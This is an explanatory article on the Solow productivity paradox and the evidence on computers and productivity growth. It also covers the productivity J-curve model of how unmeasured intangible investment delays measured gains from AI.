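# The Solow productivity paradox, the productivity J-curve and AI

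## Solow's remark and how the computer paradox was partly resolved

The Solow productivity paradox occurs when a technology is visibly spreading but measured productivity growth stays weak. It is named after the MIT economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after American firms had been buying computers for decades, and faded again about ten years later. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that artificial intelligence was repeating the pattern. In 2021 they published a model of it, the productivity J-curve, in which the statistics miss some of the investment that goes with a new technology, and so understate its gains at first and overstate them later. Computers are the main precedent for these arguments, and economists still disagree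 about parts of that history.

### What the statistics measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP), also called multifactor productivity, is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth using growth accounting, a method Solow pioneered in 1957. They weight the growth of each input by the share of income it earns, then subtract the total from output growth to get TFP growth.

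Suppose that in one year output grows 3%, capital 4% and hours worked 1%, and that capital earns one third of all income. Capital then contributes 4 × 1/3, or 1.33 percentage points, and labour contributes 1 × 2/3, or 0.67 points. Together the inputs account for 2 points of the 3, so TFP grew 1%. Labour productivity grew 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital per hour worked grew 4 − 1 = 3%, and one third of that is 1 point. This last piece is the contribution of capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked. So:

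labour productivity growth (2%) = capital share × growth in capital per hour (1/3 × 3%) + TFP growth (1%)

Half of the gain in this example comes from giving workers more equipment, and the other half from getting more out of the same labour and equipment. Fuller versions of the calculation also include labour quality, which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced.

The distinction matters for computers because they are counted both as output and as capital. A company that builds a faster machine from the same labour and materials raises TFP, since US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and so count extra computing power as extra output. An insurer that buys the machine has more capital per hour worked. Its labour productivity should rise, but its TFP does not, unless the computer adds more to output than its cost as an input implies. An economy could therefore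 adopt many useful computers and show little TFP growth outside computer manufacturing.

### The remark and the slowdown behind it

Solow made his famous remark in "We'd Better Watch Out", a review of *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. He accepted their main point, that the United States could not pay for its imported goods by selling services abroad. He was less patient with their claim that American industry had failed to exploit a revolution in programmable automation. Cohen and Zysman had written that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the effect would depend on how well firms used the new machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan. He then wrote, "You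 can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the agency that compiles the US national accounts, reports official figures in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) showing that US labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year afterwards. TFP growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the earlier rate and in more than 60 at the later one. Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text, reproduces estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison in which annual TFP growth fell between 1950–73 and 1973–87 from 2.14% to 0.50% in Germany and from 1.20% to 0.23% in Japan. Britain was the only one of his six countries to avoid the slowdown.

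Productivity growth did not improve after the oil shocks and inflation of the 1970s had passed. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites official estimates that labour productivity grew only 0.83% a year in 1988–96, half a percentage point slower than in 1972–88.

Solow's remark combined the question of why productivity growth fell after 1973 with the question of why heavy spending on computers did not revive it. Triplett quotes the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was a real problem but "not a computer problem". Answering the second question does not necessarily answer the first, and much of the later argument about whether the paradox was solved comes from confusing the two.

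### The explanations on offer

The explanation that has held up best is that there were too few computers to raise growth noticeably. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) gives a rough estimate. The stock of information technology (IT) was worth about 10% of gross national product, so if it earned 20% a year, it raised output by 2%. Firms had taken some 30 years to build up that stock, so the gain came to about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Even if the true return had been as low as −20% or as high as 40%, the effect on growth would have been only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, too small to detect in a five-trillion-dollar economy.

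Proper growth accounting gave somewhat larger numbers but led to the same conclusion. In the estimates that Triplett collected, computers made up 2% or less of the capital stock in 1993 and added between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth in the 1980s. Assuming unusually high returns on computers raised this only to 0.3 or 0.4 points. Triplett cautioned that these figures measure computers' contribution to output growth, which is subtracted when calculating TFP growth. The small stock of computers therefore explains why they did not do more for growth, but not why TFP almost stopped growing.

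Brynjolfsson leaned towards bad measurement as the explanation. Managers said they bought computers to offer more variety, faster delivery and better service, which are the benefits that output statistics capture worst. A clothing firm that adds colours and sizes has higher costs per shirt and looks less productive than a firm that makes one kind of shirt, even if customers value the choice. Griliches had already pointed out that more than 70% of private computer investment was in trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard even to define.

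Robert McGuckin and Kevin Stiroh offered some evidence for the mismeasurement argument in *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology. They noted that official statisticians extrapolated banks' output from bank employment, so banks' measured labour productivity could not change. They also compared industries that used computers heavily with the rest. In manufacturing, where measurement is better, annual labour productivity growth in the heavy users rose from 2.8% before 1973 to 5.7% in 1990–96, while in other manufacturing it fell from 3.1% to 2.6%. Outside manufacturing, the two groups had almost the same growth in 1990–96, at 0.9% and 0.8%. If computers raise productivity roughly as much in offices as in factories, the statistics were missing a lot of output.

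Triplett thought this explanation worked in the right direction but was probably too weak. Bad measurement can account for a *fall* in growth only if the errors got worse after 1973, or if the badly measured industries became a much bigger part of the economy. He saw little sign that the errors had worsened, and services had not grown enough to meet the second condition. Worsening errors would also have built up gradually, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

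The hopeful explanation was that firms had to learn to use computers and reorganise around them, so the costs came first and the benefits some years later. Paul David compared this process with the slow electrification of factories, but Triplett rejected the parallel because the price of computing had fallen far faster than that of electric power. In the early 1990s nobody could test the explanation on economy-wide figures, because both it and the view that computers were useless predicted weak growth for the time being.

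There was evidence for that view too. One study in Brynjolfsson's review found that each extra dollar of IT spending in US manufacturing returned about 80 cents. Some firms may have used computers mainly to take business from rivals, which adds nothing to total output. Triplett also suspected that people who saw innovation everywhere were counting new things instead of looking at the rate of increase. The average grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products in the second period than in the first, but the number roughly doubled, after roughly quadrupling between 1948 and 1972.

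### The speed-up after 1995

Output per hour in US business grew about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, nearly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell 15% a year in the early 1990s and almost 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. In response, firms more than quadrupled their real investment in computers in four years.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, had concluded in 1994 that there was no computer puzzle because people had expected too much from a small stock of machines. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they ran nearly the same calculation on new data and found that labour productivity growth rose from 1.53% a year in 1991–95 to 2.57% in 1996–99. They attributed about two thirds of that 1.04-point rise to IT: 0.45 points to the use of computers, software and communications equipment, and 0.26 to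 greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. Faster TFP growth in other activities added 0.41 points, and slower growth in labour quality subtracted 0.13.

The "use" figure is capital deepening, worked out as in the example above. Oliner and Sichel give the inputs for computer hardware in an earlier draft. Hardware's share of income rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and growth in the hardware stock rose from about 17% to 36% a year, so its contribution to output growth rose from about a quarter of a percentage point to 0.6. They inferred the "making" figure from prices. If chips get much cheaper relative to other goods while chip makers pay about the same for labour and materials, the makers must be getting more efficient, or they would go out of business.

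Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, reached similar totals with a broader definition of output that includes the services of homes and household durables. They attribute the one-point rise in labour productivity growth between 1990–95 and 1995–98 to capital deepening (0.49) and TFP (0.63), less 0.12 for slower growth in labour quality. They were cautious about what the rise meant, because they found little evidence that gains were spilling over from the makers of IT to its users, and productivity was still growing slowly in finance and other services, which had bought the most IT.

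Robert Gordon of Northwestern University went further in a comment published with Jorgenson and Stiroh's paper. Employers adjust staffing slowly, so when sales boom, output per hour rises for a while and later falls back. Gordon judged that the economy of the late 1990s was growing faster than it could sustain, with unemployment falling from 5.6% to 4.2%. He therefore subtracted an estimate of the temporary gain in output per hour before dividing up the remainder.

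| Percentage points a year | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1991–95, 1996–99 | 1990–95, 1995–98 | 1972–95, 1995–99 |
| Rise in labour productivity growth | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Business cycle | not separated | not separated | 0.54 |
| Changes in price measurement | not separated | not separated | 0.14 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
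| Using IT (capital deepening) | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Making IT (TFP) | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| TFP elsewhere | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0 |

The three columns have similar figures for computers but differ in the last row, where two show 0.4 points of extra TFP growth outside computer making and Gordon's shows none. Gordon then excluded all durable-goods manufacturing, about 12% of the private non-farm economy. In the rest, underlying labour productivity growth rose by 0.05 points, although capital deepening alone should have raised it by 0.33. He concluded that the return on computers had been close to zero outside durable manufacturing and that the paradox "survives intact for most of the economy".

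His result points to a weakness in growth accounting, which is that growth accountants assume what a computer earns instead of observing it. They assume that every kind of capital brings the same net return. For a personal computer in 1997, that meant a gross return of 68% a year: 4% net, 30% for depreciation and 34% for the fall in its price. If firms were wasting their computers, the calculation would still show the same contribution from computers, and the loss would appear as lower TFP elsewhere, which is how Gordon interpreted his numbers. Different assumptions can even make the estimated contribution negative. Oliner and Sichel compared four studies of what computer hardware added to output growth, using the latest period each one covered. The estimates ranged from −0.27 percentage points a year, for 1985–98, to 0.82, for 1996–98. The lowest was by Michael Kiley, and it was negative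 because he assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated the disruption.

They also replied to Gordon that it is very hard to tell a trend from a boom during the boom. Later events partly supported them, as productivity growth stayed high through the 2001 recession, which would be surprising if the gains had been purely cyclical. Using industry data, Stiroh found in *Information technology and the U.S. productivity revival* (2002) that productivity growth had accelerated significantly more in the industries that used IT most intensively, and that industries making or intensively using IT accounted for virtually all of the national acceleration. This was much stronger evidence of gains among IT users than he and Jorgenson had reported two years before. It is still a correlation, and heavy IT users may have differed from other industries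 in ways that had little to do with their computers.

### After 2004

The revival did not last. After the dot-com crash of 2000, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that IT had already become less important to growth, and they projected private-sector productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. The outcome was closer to half that. US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, a little below its pace in the slow decades that had prompted Solow's remark, even as smartphones, broadband and cloud computing spread through the economy.

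Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues reopened the question in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014). They used data on US manufacturing to test the popular claim that IT was rapidly raising productivity and making workers redundant. They separated out computer manufacturers, which also use computers heavily and whose enormous productivity gains can raise the average of any group that includes them. Among the remaining industries, they found limited evidence that productivity grew faster in the IT-intensive ones. This evidence depended on the measure they chose, and the faster growth disappeared after the late 1990s. The IT-intensive industries also shrank, although they should have expanded relative to the rest of manufacturing if IT was cutting costs. Where their output per worker did rise, it was because employment fell even faster than output.

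This result seriously weakens the claim that the late 1990s prove IT transforms the industries that adopt it. It does not overturn Stiroh's finding, because the study left out trade, finance and other services, where most business computers were. But statisticians measure output best in manufacturing, so bad data are a weak explanation for the missing gains there.

The computer paradox was therefore partly resolved. There is a good explanation for why computers had not lifted growth by 1987, which is that the stock was too small. When it became large, the same arithmetic gave a large contribution. How much computer users gained beyond ordinary capital deepening is still disputed, and whatever they gained faded within a decade. The post-1973 slowdown remains unexplained. Within their framework, Oliner and Sichel attribute it to a mysterious drop in TFP growth, which they did not try to explain.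 They and Jorgenson and Stiroh also found 0.4 percentage points of extra TFP growth outside computer making. Some of it may have come from the boom, as Gordon thought. Some may have been the return on training and software that firms had paid for years earlier and, as Brynjolfsson had noted in 1993, written off immediately as a current expense.

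## The 2017 argument that AI's gains are delayed

By 2017 the Solow paradox seemed to have returned. Machine-learning programs, which work out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, had cut the error rate in labelling a standard set of photographs from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, about the human rate. Yet US labour productivity growth had fallen after 2004, from 2.8% to 1.3% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), a book chapter first circulated in 2017, reports that productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD had data. Average growth in those countries fell from 2.3% to 1.1%. The 2008–09 recession does not explain this, because 28 of the 30 countries still show a slowdown with those two years left out.

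Robert Gordon, who had doubted the computer-driven productivity revival of the 1990s, saw slow productivity growth as a return to normal. He has described US growth between 1891 and 1972 as one big wave produced by a few clusters of great inventions. In his view, productivity growth had been in long-run decline since then, and the decade after 1995 was a one-off. He expected some further technical progress but no return to fast growth. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office moved closer to his view, lowering its ten-year forecast for labour productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5% a year.

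### Four explanations

The hopes for AI may have been false, like some earlier predictions about technology. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it too early to dismiss the optimists, partly because well-informed investors were backing AI with their own money. That is weak evidence, since investors had also backed the dot-com companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued more convincingly, using rough calculations, that a few existing technologies could add noticeably to growth.

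Another possibility was that the gains had arrived and statisticians had missed them, but four studies with different methods and data concluded that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. They include Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) and *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf. People spend a lot of time on social networks and free apps, which add little to GDP because they cost users little or nothing. But if labour productivity had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, output per hour would have been roughly 18% higher by 2016. To fill that gap, free digital goods would need to be worth nearly a fifth of measured output, and most of that value would have to be new, for the reason Triplett gave about the earlier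 slowdown.

The gains might also be real but go to a few firms, which waste much of them competing for a larger share. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting online advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between the best firms and the average firm in the same industry had also widened. However, unevenly distributed gains still add to the economy's total, so this explanation works only if firms waste enough on their rivalry to cancel the overall benefit, and nobody had shown that they did.

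Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred implementation lags as the explanation. They argued that the technology is as promising as investors believe, and productivity growth is as slow as the statistics show, because firms need many years to put a major technology to use. Investors consider future gains while the statistics measure past output, so the two differ most when technology is changing fast. This explanation conveniently fits both the optimism and the slow growth, but the evidence for it has to come from how earlier technologies spread.

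### Why the gains take time

Economists call a technology general purpose if it is in wide use, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam engines at first mainly pumped water out of coal mines. Later they led to better factory machinery, steamships and railways, which needed standard time to run their schedules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider machine learning a good candidate because so many jobs involve some kind of prediction, from diagnosing a disease to steering a car.

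Whether a technology is general purpose matters for growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, contrast general purpose technologies, which have long-lasting effects on productivity growth, with innovations whose effects fade once the market is saturated. But economists have applied the label freely. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noted that published lists had grown to include lasers and the factory system, and doubted that history had been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

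Gains are delayed because firms need time to build up enough of the new equipment to affect national figures, and to discover and make the complementary investments, such as training and new ways of organising work, that make it productive. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5% at historical cost, in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Their share of the services provided by all business equipment was still rising quickly, from 0.6% in 1979 to 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992, according to figures that David takes from Jorgenson and Stiroh.

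The best-known example of slow complementary investment is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in manufacturing in 1899 and just over half in 1919. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine typically turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors kept most of this equipment. They used "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shafting for a group of machines. This arrangement saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before.

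The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, companies could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order materials moved through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. David and Wright link this change to a jump in manufacturing TFP growth, from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades to more than 5% a year in 1919–29. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. Owners had waited to switch because their old plants still worked and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

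Electricity was only one cause of the American gains. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers strong reasons to use labour better, and they could hire from a growing number of high-school graduates. Britain, which had different schools and employers, got a much smaller boost from the same technology. Its factories were as electrified as American ones by the late 1930s, but their TFP growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. In some other industrial countries, the spread of electricity brought no lasting rise in productivity.

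David also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after more than half of its eventual users have adopted it. If unit drive lets a factory make the same goods with 20% fewer inputs, converting the first tenth of an industry cuts its inputs from 100 to 98, or 2%. Converting the sixth tenth cuts them from 90 to 88, or 2.2%. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, more factories also convert each year around the middle than at the start. Productivity gains measured when adoption is half finished are therefore a poor guide to the eventual gain.

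Triplett objected that computers got cheaper much faster than electricity had. David replied that electricity prices fell slowly only at first, by 1.3% a year in 1892–1902 but by 10% a year in 1912–20. By one estimate, the price of computer services fell 7.9% a year in 1987–93. This is a reasonable defence of comparing the two technologies, but David did not think the comparison could be used for forecasting. He found that computers had spread at almost the same rate as secondary electric motors, which drove machines on the factory floor, but warned that such matches are usually coincidences.

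Firms that bought computers provide more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large US companies over 1987–94 and compared growth in computer stocks with growth in productivity. Over one-year intervals, computers earned about a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference reflects the time firms need to reorganise. Their 2000 draft describes a wholesaler that reorganised how it handled inventory around a new computer system, after which its TFP grew more than 9% a quarter.

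Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the benefits of computers peak after about seven years. The data cover only eight years, so seven is the longest interval available, and the true peak may come later. Some of the increase in measured benefits may also come from random errors in companies' records. These errors distort a one-year change much more than a seven-year change, so computers can look less useful over short intervals than they are.

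Whole industries can take longer than single firms to adapt to a new technology. Online shopping was already well known in 1999, when it made up 0.2% of US retail sales. Its share took almost two decades to approach 10%, because retailers had to build distribution networks and customers had to change their habits.

Gains can also come in more than one wave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US labour productivity since 1970 with the figures for 1890–1940, when electric motors and internal combustion engines were spreading. Both periods began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of faster growth (1915–24 in the earlier period and 1995–2004 in the later one). Growth then slowed from 1924 to 1932 and recovered to 2.7% a year in 1933–40. If the pattern repeats, the slowdown after 2004 could be a pause before a second wave driven by AI.

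The 2017 paper states that the electrification precedent does not guarantee a similar acceleration from AI. It is a single precedent, and its second wave started at the bottom of the Great Depression, when productivity had room to rebound for reasons unrelated to motors. The electricity and IT eras also differ. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity was adopted more broadly than IT and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the IT era.

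### Whether one slow decade predicts another

Gordon's forecast depends partly on slow growth persisting. To test whether it does, Brynjolfsson and colleagues regressed ten-year averages of US labour productivity growth since 1948 on the averages for the preceding ten years. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a decade with growth one percentage point above normal tends to be followed by another such decade, while 0 would mean that the earlier decade does not help predict the next. They estimated 0.09, with a standard error of 0.18. The earlier decade accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the later one (R-squared of 0.009).

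The 50 pairs of decades overlap heavily. The average for 1991–2000 shares nine of its ten years with the average for 1992–2001, so the second adds very little information. The period from 1948 to 2016 contains fewer than seven separate decades, which allows only about half a dozen independent comparisons. Allowing for errors that move together within a decade raised the standard error to 0.28. The usual 95% range then runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, and at the top of that range more than half of a slow decade's shortfall would carry over into the next.

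The test therefore shows that nobody can confidently extrapolate from one bad decade, but it does not show that slow growth fails to persist. It also isn't evidence that AI will raise growth. After a decade of 1.3% growth, the regression predicts about 2.1% a year because that is close to the post-war average.

### Drivers and call centres

The 2017 paper based its positive case for faster growth on particular technologies, such as driverless vehicles. In 2016 about 3.5 million Americans worked as drivers in private industry, out of 122 million private non-farm workers. If driverless vehicles allowed 1.5 million drivers to do the same work, the economy would need 120 million workers to produce the same output, and output per worker would rise by 122/120 − 1, or 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

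They did the same for call centres, which employed about 2.2 million people. If AI replaced 60% of them, labour productivity would rise by about 1%, or 0.1 points a year over a decade. Together the two examples would recover less than a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown, so the optimistic case depends on several more technologies of this size. These estimates leave out new services that driverless cars might make possible, which would raise the gain. They also leave out the engineers and other workers needed to develop the vehicles, who could outnumber the replaced drivers in the early years.

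Neither change had happened on this scale by 2026. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and many companies use chatbots to answer customers. But Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay that draws on research from 2026, reports that AI has so far had remarkably little effect on employment in either direction. That would be hard to reconcile with the loss of two million driving jobs or most call-centre jobs. The 2017 paper gives no start date for its ten years, so its calculations are not wrong, but a decade that started in 2016 would be over.

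### Objections

The delay argument can explain why AI had not yet raised productivity growth, but it has trouble explaining why growth fell after 2004, when there was hardly any AI to invest in. "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" suggests that spending on an unfinished technology can lower measured productivity. Its example is the $80 billion that companies put into autonomous vehicles in 2014–17, which it estimated had reduced measured labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. The slowdown after 2004 was 15 times as large and started a decade before that spending.

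Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples because they succeeded, so they are also a biased sample. Someone who reasoned from steam and electricity to nuclear power in the 1950s would have expected a boom that never came. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that success is not assured, and even say that most firms' attempts at changes this large fail. They reply that the case for AI rests on what the technology can do as well as on history. The driver and call-centre calculations are therefore more important than they look, because we could not tell a delayed success from a failure from the historical parallel alone.

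The argument is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the lag will last. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, which summarizes the research, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity, while electric motors and computers each took about 25. If the lag began with the machine-learning advances of the early 2010s, an AI boom could arrive anytime from the late 2030s to the early 2060s and still fit these precedents. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow once AI was in broad use, this would not show that AI was having no effect.

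The date from which the delay is measured can also change. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Rock thinks that the AI now likely to be affecting productivity statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. He may be right, but if the delay restarts with each new generation of AI, the predicted gains can be postponed indefinitely. The argument is easier to test by comparing firms. If it is correct, companies that retrain staff and redesign work around AI should eventually become more productive than those that only buy the software.

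The Harvard economist Rebecca Henderson, who studies why established firms struggle to change, responded in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"* (Henderson, 2019). She guessed that the account was right that the need to reorganise would hold AI back, but expected AI to spread more slowly than the authors did. An executive at a large accounting firm had told her that the firm planned to cut graduate hiring by 75% within four to five years. She feared that such cuts, and job losses among drivers, could cause a public backlash against AI.

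David's factories may show a threshold more than a gradual rise. A reader commenting on Syverson's essay argues that factories gained nothing from unit drive until they had replaced the old power system and rebuilt around the new one. This is too strong for electrification as a whole, since group drive saved some energy, but the large gains required a new layout, and changing only part of the layout did not bring a proportional share of them. National productivity can still rise gradually if firms cross the threshold at different times. In the 1920s many crossed it within a few years of each other because power was cheap, labour was expensive and money for new plants was easy to raise. If AI works the same way, the number of firms using it is a poor guide to how close the gains are, because a firm that adds AI to its existing routines may be at the equivalent of the group-drive stage.

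## How unmeasured investment produces the J-curve

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who together produce $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology, and output falls to $9 million. The firm still employs 100 people and owns the same machines, so its measured productivity drops 10%. But the redesigned processes are an asset. If they are worth the $1 million of goods the ten workers would otherwise have made, the firm's true output is still $10 million. Statisticians miss the asset because the firm records the workers' wages as a running cost and never sells the processes at an observable price.

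The next year the ten workers go back to making goods, and the new processes raise output to $10.2 million. Measured productivity is now 2% higher than at the start, because output has risen and measured inputs have not. The extra output is a return on unmeasured capital that the firm paid for, like the return on a new machine. If the gain lasts ten years, the return is about 15% a year. Measured TFP has fallen and then risen above its starting point, although true TFP has not changed.

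In their 2018 working paper *The Productivity J-Curve*, later revised for publication, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this path of the error after a pattern in trade. When a country's currency falls, its imports cost more immediately, but buyers take time to switch, so the trade balance worsens before it improves.

Adopting a technology can also cause a real loss of efficiency. Staff make mistakes with an unfamiliar system, output falls, and the firm has no asset to show for it. Better statistics would remove the first kind of dip but not this one. The model does not fully separate the two kinds of dip, because it also includes adjustment costs, which are the output a firm loses by installing equipment quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these costs as intangible investment. Michael Kiley had treated similar disruption as a plain loss, and his estimate of computers' contribution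 to growth was negative.

The uncounted value of free apps is a separate problem because it concerns benefits to consumers and lasts as long as they use the apps. The J-curve arises from firms' unmeasured investment, and the resulting error in measured productivity growth changes sign over time. Syverson could therefore reject free digital goods as the main explanation for slow productivity growth after 2004 and still help develop the J-curve.

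### The error formula

For a single type of capital, such as software, the 2018 draft has this formula:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (intangible multiplier − 1) × (measured investment ÷ measured output) × (investment growth − capital growth)

The intangible multiplier is the market value that goes with each dollar of measured investment. If it is 3, each dollar spent on software comes with $2 of hidden investment, so software spending of 2% of output implies hidden investment of 4% of output. The last bracket compares the growth of investment, which is part of output, with the growth of the capital stock, which is an input. The formula assumes that hidden investment and hidden capital grow at the same rates as measured investment and capital.

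Early in a technology's spread, investment might grow 25% a year and the stock 10%. Statisticians then miss 4% × 25%, or 1 percentage point, of output growth. They also miss 4% × 10%, or 0.4 points, of input growth, which makes firms look more efficient than they are. The missed output growth is larger, so measured TFP growth is 0.6 points too low. Some years later, investment growth might have slowed to 5%, with the stock still growing 15% a year because of recent heavy spending. Statisticians then miss more input growth than output growth, so measured TFP growth is too high.

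| Phase | Investment growth | Capital growth | Missed output growth | Missed input growth | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 25% | 10% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points too low |
| Using | 5% | 15% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points too high |
| Steady state | 5% | 5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | correct |

When investment grows at a steady rate, the capital stock eventually grows at the same rate. Suppose a firm has $100 of software that loses 20% of its value each year. If the firm buys $25 more, its stock grows 5%, to $105. If it then spends 5% more, or $26.25, while $21 of the old stock wears out, the stock grows 5% again, to $110.25. The firm still makes unmeasured investments every year, but the missed output growth and the missed input growth cancel. In a boom they no longer cancel, because spending can jump within a year while the stock takes many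 years to build.

The cancellation is exact only because the draft's formula weights hidden investment and hidden capital equally. In the 2017 paper, the three economists weighted hidden capital by the income it earns and hidden investment by its share of output. Capital usually earns more than firms reinvest in it, so those weights would leave measured growth slightly too high even in steady state. The published article replaces the draft's formula, but the mechanism is the same.

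While measured TFP growth is too low, the measured level of TFP falls further below the true level. The gap starts to close only when measured growth becomes too high. A technology can therefore cause TFP growth to be overstated while the level of TFP is still understated.

### Reading hidden investment from share prices

The formula is of little use without the multiplier, and firms do not report what they spend on reorganising. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) says that good measures of the intangible capital tied to IT are elusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the value of this capital from stock prices, because investors pay for assets they expect to be profitable, even those missing from the balance sheet. If a company with $1 million of computers is worth $3 million more than an otherwise identical company with none, the extra $2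 million presumably reflects trained staff, better processes and similar assets.

To make this comparison for research and development (R&D), they regressed the market value of US listed companies between 1961 and 2017 on the companies' assets. In the draft, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with $1.00 to $1.02 of market value, about what one would expect if the accounts are right. Each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $2.36 to $2.98. The R&D figure fell to between $1.85 and $2.20 when they added past selling and administrative spending to the regression as a rough stand-in for investment in organisation. Some of the value that had seemed to come from R&D probably came from other assets that research-heavy companies own.

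They had no similar company data for software and hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for both. Their guide was *Intangible Assets*, in which Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) found that a dollar of computer capital went with as much as $11.80 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $4 to $20. The correction to growth is proportional to the multiplier minus one, so a multiplier of 4 would produce a third of the correction that 10 does.

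A large multiplier for computers is at least plausible. Hitt and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms that combined IT with certain ways of organising work had significantly higher productivity. This supports the idea that investors are paying partly for organisation, but it doesn't establish a particular dollar amount.

### Why R&D has almost no J-curve and software a large one

American companies have invested heavily in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, so R&D investment and the R&D stock grow at nearly the same pace, and the last bracket of the formula is close to zero. With a multiplier of 2.5, an investment share of 3% and a gap of half a percentage point between the two growth rates, the error would be 0.02 percentage points a year. In the draft, the corrections for missed output and missed input are both substantial but almost equal, so corrected TFP barely differs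 from the official series.

Software investment started later and has mostly grown faster than the software stock. With a multiplier of 10, an investment share of 2% and a gap of 4 points, the error would be 0.7 points a year. The draft's actual estimates vary a lot, with measured TFP growth about 1.6 points a year too low at the end of the 1990s, almost right in 2010, and 0.86 points too low by the end of 2016. The accumulated effect put the true level of TFP about 18% above the measured level.

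Computer hardware was further along its curve. Firms slowed their hardware investment after the dot-com crash and again in the 2008–09 recession. By 2016, according to the draft, hardware was making measured TFP growth about 0.2 points too high, although the measured level of TFP was still 4.4% too low. Software and hardware therefore distorted measured growth in opposite directions that year. The effect on the whole economy is the sum of several J-curves at different stages.

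### What the correction changes

The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a final estimate that US TFP, corrected for intangibles tied to hardware and software, was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The draft had 15.9% for 2004 and 22% for 2017, so 15.9% appears in both versions by coincidence, for different years.

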